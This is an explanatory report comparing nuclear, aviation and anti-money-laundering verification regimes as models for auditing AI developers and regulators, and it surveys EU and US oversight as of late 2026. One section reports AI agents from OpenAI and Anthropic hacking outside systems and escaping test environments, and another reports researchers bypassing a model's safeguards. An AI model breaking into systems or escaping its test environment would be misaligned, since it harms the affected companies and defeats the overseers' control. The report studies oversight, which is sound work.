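Argentina and Brazil have long declined to sign the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to safeguards agreements that the IAEA developed after the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme. A state that accepts the protocol gives the IAEA more information about its nuclear activities and access to more places. Marco Marzo, who was ABACC's secretary in 2024, explains in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2025) that the protocol gave safeguards the new goal of establishing that a state has declared all its nuclear material and facilities.

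According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023), Brazil objects to treating a voluntary measure as the standard for everybody and argues that ABACC is a substitute for it. This argument has some merit. Two inspectorates already examine the country's nuclear plants, and one is staffed partly by engineers from a neighbour that would have good reason to worry about a Brazilian bomb. ABACC can also order special inspections if it finds that routine ones have not provided enough information, and NTI says these may extend to additional information or places.

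The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, had to confront this argument when it revised its guidelines on exporting technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, describes how the group's 46 members agreed the revision at a meeting in the Netherlands in June 2011.

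A 2008 draft would have required a buyer to have the Additional Protocol or a regional arrangement that "operates to achieve the same objective". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the drafters included the regional option to satisfy Brazil and Argentina. Under the more guarded final wording, which the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) reproduces, suppliers should authorise a sale only if the buyer has the protocol or, "pending this", is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional system of accounting and control.

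The Brazilian government announced that the NSG had recognised the four-party agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the protocol. This was correct in practice, because Brazil could now meet the export condition without signing the protocol. But "pending this" implies that the protocol should follow eventually, and the final clause no longer describes a regional arrangement as achieving the same objective. The NSG also decided only who could buy certain technology, and did not test whether ABACC's inspectors would discover what the IAEA could under the protocol. An account in the Cyber Policy Portal's database describes the guarantees as equivalent "in political terms", which seems about right.

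Critics had objected before the decision. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, argued that exempting the two countries would undermine the separate goal of establishing the protocol. Another Carnegie Endowment analysis (2011) called the language of the 2008 draft a cause for concern. Part of the worry is that other states could ask why they should accept wider access if Brazil can buy the same technology without it.

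On the technical question, the critics have the better case. ABACC's routine inspections mainly establish that declared material is where it is recorded as being. The Additional Protocol is meant to help find undeclared material, and more inspections at declared plants would do little to achieve that. ABACC's special inspections might help, but they do not give the IAEA the extra information and access that the protocol would. Audits of known AI developers have the same limitation.

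Brazil's legal position is stronger, because an IAEA General Conference resolution, quoted in the Hiroshima Report, encourages all states to accept the Additional Protocol but calls this a sovereign decision. States that joined on easier terms, as Argentina and Brazil did, have little reason to accept new obligations later. An agreement on AI could therefore make wider access a condition of membership from the start.

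### What Britain had to rebuild

A country can also leave its regional inspectorate. Euratom had inspected all of Britain's civil nuclear facilities since 1973. As a state with nuclear weapons, Britain had no duty under the NPT to accept safeguards, but it had volunteered for them in an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that took effect in 1978. In March 2017 the British government gave notice that it would leave Euratom along with the European Union.

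Sudakovova cites the lawyer Silke Goldberg, who considered the decision a political choice that reflected the government's reluctance to accept a foreign institution's jurisdiction. The quality of Euratom's inspections had little to do with the decision. Even a competent inspectorate can therefore lose access for reasons it cannot control.

Britain had to replace much more than the inspectors. Sudakovova, writing in January 2019, lists what it needed:

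- additional safeguards inspectors at its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with the training and institutional capacity to support them
- an IT system to track nuclear material across the country
- a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the old one
- new cooperation agreements with other countries on nuclear trade
- safeguards equipment, some of which already stood in British plants but belonged to Euratom

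Under the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018, Euratom's equipment in Britain would pass to British ownership, with rules for reimbursing the European Union. The agreement also required the new British system to match Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage. The government planned to have the IT system working by the end of 2018, so that it could run alongside Euratom's before taking over in March 2019.

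These plans were made before Britain left, so they do not show how well the replacement worked. They do show that the IAEA could not fill the gap just by sending more inspectors, because its inspectors check accounts that somebody else has to keep, and in Britain that had been partly Euratom's job. The plan to run two systems side by side was sensible, and it was possible because Britain had given two years' notice. States that relied on a regional body of AI auditors could write a similar overlap into their agreement, requiring any country that wished to leave to admit the old auditors until its new ones were ready.

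### Shared work and separate conclusions

Marzo argues that the IAEA still makes too little use of its regional partners. By his figures, states covered by Euratom or ABACC accounted for about 37 per cent of the IAEA's safeguards costs in 2023. He says that a group of experts convened by the IAEA's head in 1999 proposed ways to take regional systems into account in planning and evaluation, but that the secretariat did not take them up. Other studies suggested using audit procedures and statistics to test regional findings, which would have let the IAEA repeat a sample of the work instead of attending most of it. Marzo says the IAEA did not act on these suggestions either.

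Euratom's staff had similar ambitions. *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 2011, 19 years after the New Partnership Approach, the IAEA and the European Commission set up a joint group to look for ways the IAEA could make better use of Euratom's system.

The 37 per cent does not prove that the IAEA is wasting money, since many of these countries have large nuclear industries and would be expensive to inspect under any arrangement. Marzo also led an agency whose standing would rise if the IAEA relied on it more. The IAEA considers how effective a regional system is when it plans its work in a country, but Marzo's most persuasive point is that it has never published what a system must do to count as effective. Without such a standard, a regional inspectorate cannot know which improvements would lead to fewer IAEA inspections,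 and other governments cannot judge whether a reduction was justified. Marzo proposes some conditions, including independence from governments, trained inspectors with suitable instruments, and criteria compatible with the IAEA's.

The IAEA has shared its planning, cameras, laboratories and many routine tasks, but it keeps the final judgement to itself. Under Article 19 of the Euratom agreement, if the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it may report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The Board must first consider the assurance that existing safeguards provide and give Euratom or the state concerned every reasonable opportunity to supply more, but it needs neither Euratom's agreement nor proof of diversion. A regional inspectorate that withheld its evidence would therefore expose its member states to such a report.

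## Can an international body audit regulators instead of companies?

The IAEA shares much of its work with regional inspectors, but its own staff still go into nuclear plants and measure material. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, leaves the inspection of airlines and aircraft to national authorities and audits those authorities. Other governments decide how to respond to the results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, similarly assesses governments and leaves them to supervise the banks. A 2023 proposal would apply this method to AI by having an international body certify a country's system of regulation, without needing to examine the developers there itself.

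### How ICAO scores a country's oversight

ICAO started its audit programme in 1999, after accidents became more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s. It divides a state's safety oversight into eight "critical elements". The table shows the average scores, in per cent, that ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives for 159 states.

| Element | What the state must have or do | 2014 | 2024 |
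|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | Detailed national rules that conform to international standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| State system | Authorities with enough qualified staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified personnel | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
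| Guidance and tools | Current manuals, equipment and safety information for those staff | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they begin an aviation activity | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | Continuing checks on licence holders, and on anybody who does oversight work on the authority's behalf | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of known problems, with enforcement if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

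The scores come from a questionnaire. The 2020 edition, which ICAO used from 2022 to 2024, had 790 questions. Each belongs to one of the eight elements and to one of eight audit areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and the state's score is the number of satisfactory questions divided by the number of applicable ones. The average score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, and ICAO put it at 69 per cent for 2025.

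The burden of proof lies with the state. If auditors cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, they record a finding. The audit question stays marked unsatisfactory until the state has corrected every deficiency in the finding and ICAO has verified the evidence. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its headquarters, but it has to send a team to see whether inspectors follow the procedure. Placing the same burden of proof on AI regulators would help their auditors, who would not have to prove that a secretive regulator had failed.

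Because every question counts equally, a gap in training records can lower a state's score as much as a gap in inspections. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety.

The most serious result of an ICAO audit is a Significant Safety Concern. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which contains the proposal for AI, describes this as a possible deficiency in a state's ability to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services. ICAO then usually helps the state correct the problem. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train people there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses.

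The penalties come from other governments, because ICAO cannot ground aircraft itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own programme to assess whether countries meet ICAO standards, and it can bar the airlines of those that do not. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country with weak oversight could therefore lose access to some of the world's largest aviation markets.

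### Better laws, slower enforcement

States do respond to the audits. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent after a validation visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Such visits focus on problems that the state says it has fixed, so a large rise is less surprising than it would be after a fresh audit. Repeat audits are a harder test. ICAO compared 89 pairs of them over ten years and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by about 15. ICAO considers this a positive effect of the programme, and scores did rise on average. But a regulator that passed its last audit had a substantial chance of doing worse in the next one, so a regulator's certificate should expire.

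The first five elements in the table, which cover laws, institutions, staff and guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points between 2014 and 2024. The last three, which cover what regulators do with them, rose by an average of 3.7. In West and Central Africa, the average for legislation reached 82.6 per cent, while the average for resolving safety issues was 35.7. Passing a law is easier than making an airline obey it, and it is also easier for auditors to confirm.

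It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. ICAO calculates that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than there would have been at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. But ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. The audits began in 1999, so they can explain at most part of that decline.

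ICAO also audits slowly. It carried out almost 100 audits and other activities between 2022 and 2024, and postponed ten at the states' request. By the end of 2024, 34 of its 193 members had received no audit or validation under the system it had adopted about a decade earlier. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the programme depended partly on unstable funding and heavily on consultants and staff on loan. Three of the eight audit areas had no dedicated officer. An AI regulator's competence could become outdated much faster than an aviation regulator's, so a body that audited AI regulators would need steadier funding and more frequent visits.

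### How FATF separates laws from results

A country could ban money laundering and require its banks to report suspicious payments, but never prosecute anybody. FATF tries to catch this by assessing each country in two ways, described in its *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the country has the laws, regulations and legal powers that FATF's 40 Recommendations require. For effectiveness, they check whether the country achieves 11 results, called immediate outcomes, given the risks it faces.

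Assessors from other member countries conduct these peer reviews. They focus on the areas of greatest risk, because a government could otherwise build an impressive record from easy investigations and convictions. An AI regulator could similarly fine small companies for minor breaches while leaving the largest training runs alone. Its number of enforcement actions would then be a poor measure of how well it controlled the main danger.

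FATF began a new round of evaluations in 2024 and plans to complete it in six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten years on average. Under procedures from FATF (2022), a country has three years to correct the deficiencies identified in its evaluation. If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern.

FATF also keeps two public lists (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). Countries on the "grey list" have strategic deficiencies but have committed to an action plan with deadlines. The "black list" is for countries with more serious deficiencies, and FATF asks other governments to make their banks examine business with those countries more closely. It also calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but not against Myanmar, the only other country on the black list after FATF's October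 2026 meeting.

The lists affect countries through the decisions of banks and governments abroad. A US bank that holds an account for a foreign bank must consider how well the foreign bank's home country controls money laundering, and a FATF listing is an obvious reason to reconsider. Grey-listing does not require the bank to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to the country, but honest companies there may still face more questions and delays, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform.

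Countries work to get off the grey list. FATF (2025) removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa after they completed their action plans. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that a year later FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco after an on-site visit to each. At the same meeting, FATF warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly. The lists seem to have much less effect on Iran and North Korea, which have less access to foreign banks to lose.

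It is much less clear whether the system reduces money laundering. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76 per cent of countries complied with the 40 Recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but they concede that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to measure. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had received a low rating for effectiveness. As in aviation, governments improved their laws more readily than their enforcement.

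Low-income countries have also been over-represented on the grey list, and more than half of the listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). FATF (2024) therefore changed its priorities to concentrate on its members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It generally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. A body that audited AI regulators would do well to start with that rule, because a weak regulator matters most where developers have the chips to train dangerous models.

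### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA, among the most experienced regulators in the world, had certified the aircraft in 2017. The United States had scored well above the average in ICAO's audits.

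Like many aviation authorities, the FAA lets employees of a manufacturer do some certification work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how this had worked for the MAX and reported in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the certification work. In 2020 the staff of the US House transportation committee described several cases in which these employees had failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems.

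ICAO's audits cover delegation. The surveillance element requires a state to supervise anybody who carries out oversight for it. ICAO also warns that a state remains responsible for whatever it delegates, and that it still needs enough staff to deal with the other organisation and process the information it provides. The FAA's failure was in supervising its delegates. But an auditor could reasonably find that a regulator has a system for this supervision even if the regulator has misunderstood one piece of software on one aircraft.

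The scoring makes this worse. With 700 applicable questions, one unsatisfactory answer on the supervision of delegates would lower a state's score by about a seventh of a percentage point, so a country could score above 99 per cent and still have the weakness that mattered for the MAX. FATF's approach would have done somewhat better because it rates results separately from the quality of the legislation. But it still rates a whole country, and the FAA's results before October 2018 looked excellent.

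Other regulators provided a check that the audits could not. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so the next day, while the FAA waited until 13 March. European regulators then carried out their own review before they let the aircraft fly again. They could do this because they had the legal power to overrule the American certificate in their own airspace and engineers who understood the aircraft. States that relied on each other's AI audits would need to keep some of that power and expertise.

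The audits can still identify countries with no qualified inspectors, so one failure does not make them worthless. But the case is very relevant to AI, where regulators are likely to depend on developers at least as heavily as the FAA depended on Boeing. Trager and colleagues note that a few private organisations have most of the technical expertise needed to write standards for advanced AI.

### A proposal to certify AI regulators

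Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. It would then certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulatory systems) by examining whether they had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also assess results, as FATF does with its 11 outcomes.

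The proposal sketches the rules that a certified country might need. The country would license the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. Developers would have to describe a planned model, its data and its hardware to the national regulator before training. Data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. The example compute threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the two-state agreement imagined earlier. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure as algorithms improved.

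A small country that found such a regulator too expensive to build could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, while its own courts and officials imposed any penalties. The IAIO would then inspect companies in that country and audit regulators elsewhere. Countries with leading developers would presumably use their own regulators, since the proposal relies on national regulators as a "firewall" for commercial secrets.

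Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. If a carmaker in a certified country designed its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified one, other certified countries would have to turn the cars away.

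Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes a basic and a strong version of enforcement. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade, while in the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a violator because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under the strong version, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one or a few key markets left, others might follow, and the agreement could fall back to the basic version or collapse.

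Most of these features come from existing organisations. As in aviation, an international body would audit governments and help the weaker ones, while national authorities controlled access to their own markets. Writing enforcement into national law is an idea taken partly from shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way, and foreign ports may detain or turn away a state's ships if it fails to meet key standards. The test of results comes from FATF.

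The comparison with aviation and shipping is weakest at the border. Officials can check which country is responsible for an aircraft when it lands or a ship when it enters port, but a car carries no visible trace of the model that helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. They also think the restrictions would comply with international trade law, although governments might have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Chips are physical goods with few producers, so the scheme's export controls look considerably more practical than its import restrictions.

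### Why the proposal leaves out military AI

The IAIO would cover all AI except systems built under the direct authority of a state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack expect those systems to need a different regulatory approach.

The full proposal gives three reasons for starting with civilian AI. Private companies were producing most of the leading models, and in 2022 US companies invested about $47 billion in AI while the US government invested about $3 billion. Governments were already discussing civilian rules, so an international agreement on them seemed feasible. Arms control is slow and often fails, so Trager and colleagues did not want civilian regulation to wait for it. They also hoped that methods tested on companies could later help govern military systems.

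These are good reasons for the order of work, but the exclusion leaves a large gap in verification. A government could escape the rules by moving a project from a company to a defence laboratory, and its civilian regulator could still have a perfect record. Other governments would need a separate way to check military data centres, or at least to confirm that civilian developers had not transferred their largest projects there.

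### Objections to certifying AI regulators

Very few countries host leading AI developers. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant machine-learning systems from 2022 in which the United States, Britain and China produced 27 of the 36. While ICAO and FATF can compare many similar regulators and put pressure on the worst, a body for AI might issue dozens of certificates, only two or three of which would matter much for the most dangerous models.

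The authors answer that capabilities will spread. Running an advanced model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more countries will have users who could cause harm if they obtained the model. This justifies wide membership in the long run. In the short run, the few countries with leading developers would need much closer examination than the rest, and an average score would be almost meaningless.

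Those same countries may refuse to take part, or may ignore an unfavourable result. Trager and colleagues accept that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. They would also let a smaller group of willing countries start first and admit others later. The main incentive to join would be access to the members' markets.

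That incentive should work well on a medium-sized country that needs foreign chips and customers. It would be weaker for the United States or China, whose absence would also remove much of the market that makes the threat effective. A powerful state will sometimes let foreigners assess its regulators. In October 2026, FATF adopted a peer review of the United States, which it planned to publish in December, according to The Tribune. But the United States has its own reasons to want the controls on dirty money that FATF examined, and the assessors did not need to learn how to build a strategic technology.

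Secrecy could cause problems even if international staff never entered a developer's offices. Suppose a company found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. A regulator that knew this would want to lower the compute threshold, but explaining why could reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could restrict such information to a few trusted staff, as the IAEA does with national intelligence, or consider a recommended standard without seeing the technical explanation. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not solve it, and think states will sometimes withhold information that the public interest requires them to share.

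The remaining objection is that a sound regulator can approve an unsafe system, as happened with the 737 MAX. The test of results would be a partial safeguard, although it works best after something has gone wrong. Trager and colleagues also suggest that states with advanced technical knowledge could assess other countries themselves, as the FAA does in aviation. But they note that the FAA's programme assesses a country's ability to oversee its airlines, not the individual airlines. A second audit of the regulator could therefore easily miss the same fault.

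They do offer a more direct option, in which the IAIO or a leading state would monitor companies abroad as a condition of trade. They warn that this would be controversial and might make the IAIO's certificate less valuable, since a certified country could still face foreign inspectors. Foreign monitoring would also expose the secrets that certification is supposed to protect. A less intrusive addition would be to let the international body re-examine a sample of the national regulator's decisions on particular models. This would give it some evidence about individual audits, which a score for the whole country cannot provide.

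## What do audits of AI developers check today, and who orders them?

The proposal to certify AI regulators assumes that such regulators exist. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote that the European Union, the United States and China all had laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit developers, in addition to developers' self-reporting. As of December 2026, this is a fair description of the law in the EU and, within limits, in China. It is less accurate for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The US federal government tests models that companies choose to submit, and it keeps the rules for those tests secret.

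### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can evaluate a model to check whether the company is meeting its obligations or the model poses systemic risks. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

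The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission tells the company what access to provide and by when. It can ask for the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure running the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during use. The access may include everything the company's own employees have.

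This is much more access than an outside tester usually gets. Someone who can only send questions to a model learns how it answers them. An examiner with the weights can also modify the model, for example by training away its tendency to refuse, and see what it could do without its safeguards. The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging that would record the examiners' work, because the company could otherwise learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model to pass them.

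The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The company may object to an expert but does not choose one. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. But the people who know most about testing advanced models often work under contract to the companies that make them. The regulation does not automatically exclude such people, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

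In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and initial evidence of an infringement. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The regulation protects business secrets in some detail, but it does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations and has no procedure for sending them to governments outside the EU. A foreign government that wanted to rely on the Commission's work would need a separate agreement to see the evidence.

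### The first European inquiries

The European Commission has two obvious cases to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

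In October the European Commission's AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists the subjects as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far the Commission has not publicly acknowledged using its power to examine a model directly.

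The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

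The official's position is a reasonable response to these two cases, but it makes the Commission's authority depend on a model escaping. If a company trained a model that could help design a biological weapon and kept it securely in the laboratory, the Commission would apparently have no grounds to examine it until the company prepared to release it. The two states imagined at the start wanted to hear about a large training run before it began. On this reading, European law gives them a thorough examination of finished products but much less information about what happens before a product is finished.

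The inquiries also strain relations with the United States. Both companies are American, and Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. To the US government, a Commission evaluation of OpenAI would be an inspection by a foreign government, even though the Commission would be enforcing the rules of its own market.

### Federal testing in the United States

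*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".

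The order's text sets an earlier deadline than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe, because trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, would normally receive a model before the public does. The government helps choose those partners.

The order makes participation voluntary and bars the use of this part to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also bases the designation of covered models on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology might never qualify for review.

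The government had tested models before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave the department's standards agency access to both companies' major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting. CAISI did publish some assessments, but in June officials told it to stop publishing while the government implemented the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued its internal testing.

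### Are the voluntary tests really voluntary?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a company from offering a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes what happened. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which then performed cybersecurity tasks the safeguards should have blocked. The department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

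Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. The government and the company negotiated these terms privately, so other developers could not learn from the terms what the government would require of them.

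On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. About two weeks later, the government approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a request.

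The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, but its argument about incentives is convincing. OpenAI publicly said it limited the release because the government asked it to. There is weaker evidence about what happens to a company that refuses to submit a model for testing. OpenAI's limited release and the order against Anthropic both came before the government completed the framework at the end of July, and the order followed a reported flaw in a model that was already public.

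A company might also challenge such an order in court. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but according to an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, this theory fits chatbots poorly. The model has not yet written the answers a foreign user might request, and the Commerce Department has previously taken the view that potential access alone is not a release. The analysis also notes that in May 2025 the department rescinded a rule that would have placed model weights on its control list. The government's power to stop a model's release may therefore be less secure than it looked in June.

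Export controls are a penalty, not an audit. In the Fable 5 case, the evidence reportedly came from researchers at another company. If the government tested the model itself, it did not publish the results.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

In August, officials told a handful of technology firms that the government would not publish the White House framework for testing AI models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that companies that had not been briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's head, Sam Altman, said so in an interview,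 where he called the process "productive".

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), citing the government's letter of 30 October, reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. They include a seven-page document of 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

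There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a developer knew the exact test questions, it could train a model to do badly on them, and a list of the most worrying results would interest hostile hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that the collected details of several companies' models could become a target. But these reasons apply mainly to the test questions and results, and less to the rest of the framework, such as how the government decides which models to cover and what it does when a model performs too well at hacking.

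For another country, the secrecy is a larger problem than the voluntary participation. Suppose the US government told China that it had reviewed a new American model and found the risks acceptable. Chinese officials could not tell which tests the model had taken, what result would have counted as a failure, or whether the government could have stopped the release. It is also unclear whether American companies may show the same model to another government. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists this in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open.

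### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the companies' responsibilities. It describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
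2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring works as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The list of risks is broader than the cyber capabilities that decide which models the federal government reviews. But under the accord, the external auditor checks only whether the company's controls operate as the company itself intends. If the company had decided to test its models for help with biological weapons only once a year, an auditor could confirm that the yearly test took place and worked properly, but would not have to object that once a year is too seldom.

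According to the National Law Review, the accord also sets no standards for the auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and no requirement to publish their reports. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no government agency approves them. The accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. At present the reports go no further than the company's board. If Congress required the external audit, set standards for it and had the results sent to a federal agency, the third layer would become a national audit that a foreign government could at least ask to see.

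### California and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a binding law passed in 2025, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the role outside evaluators played.

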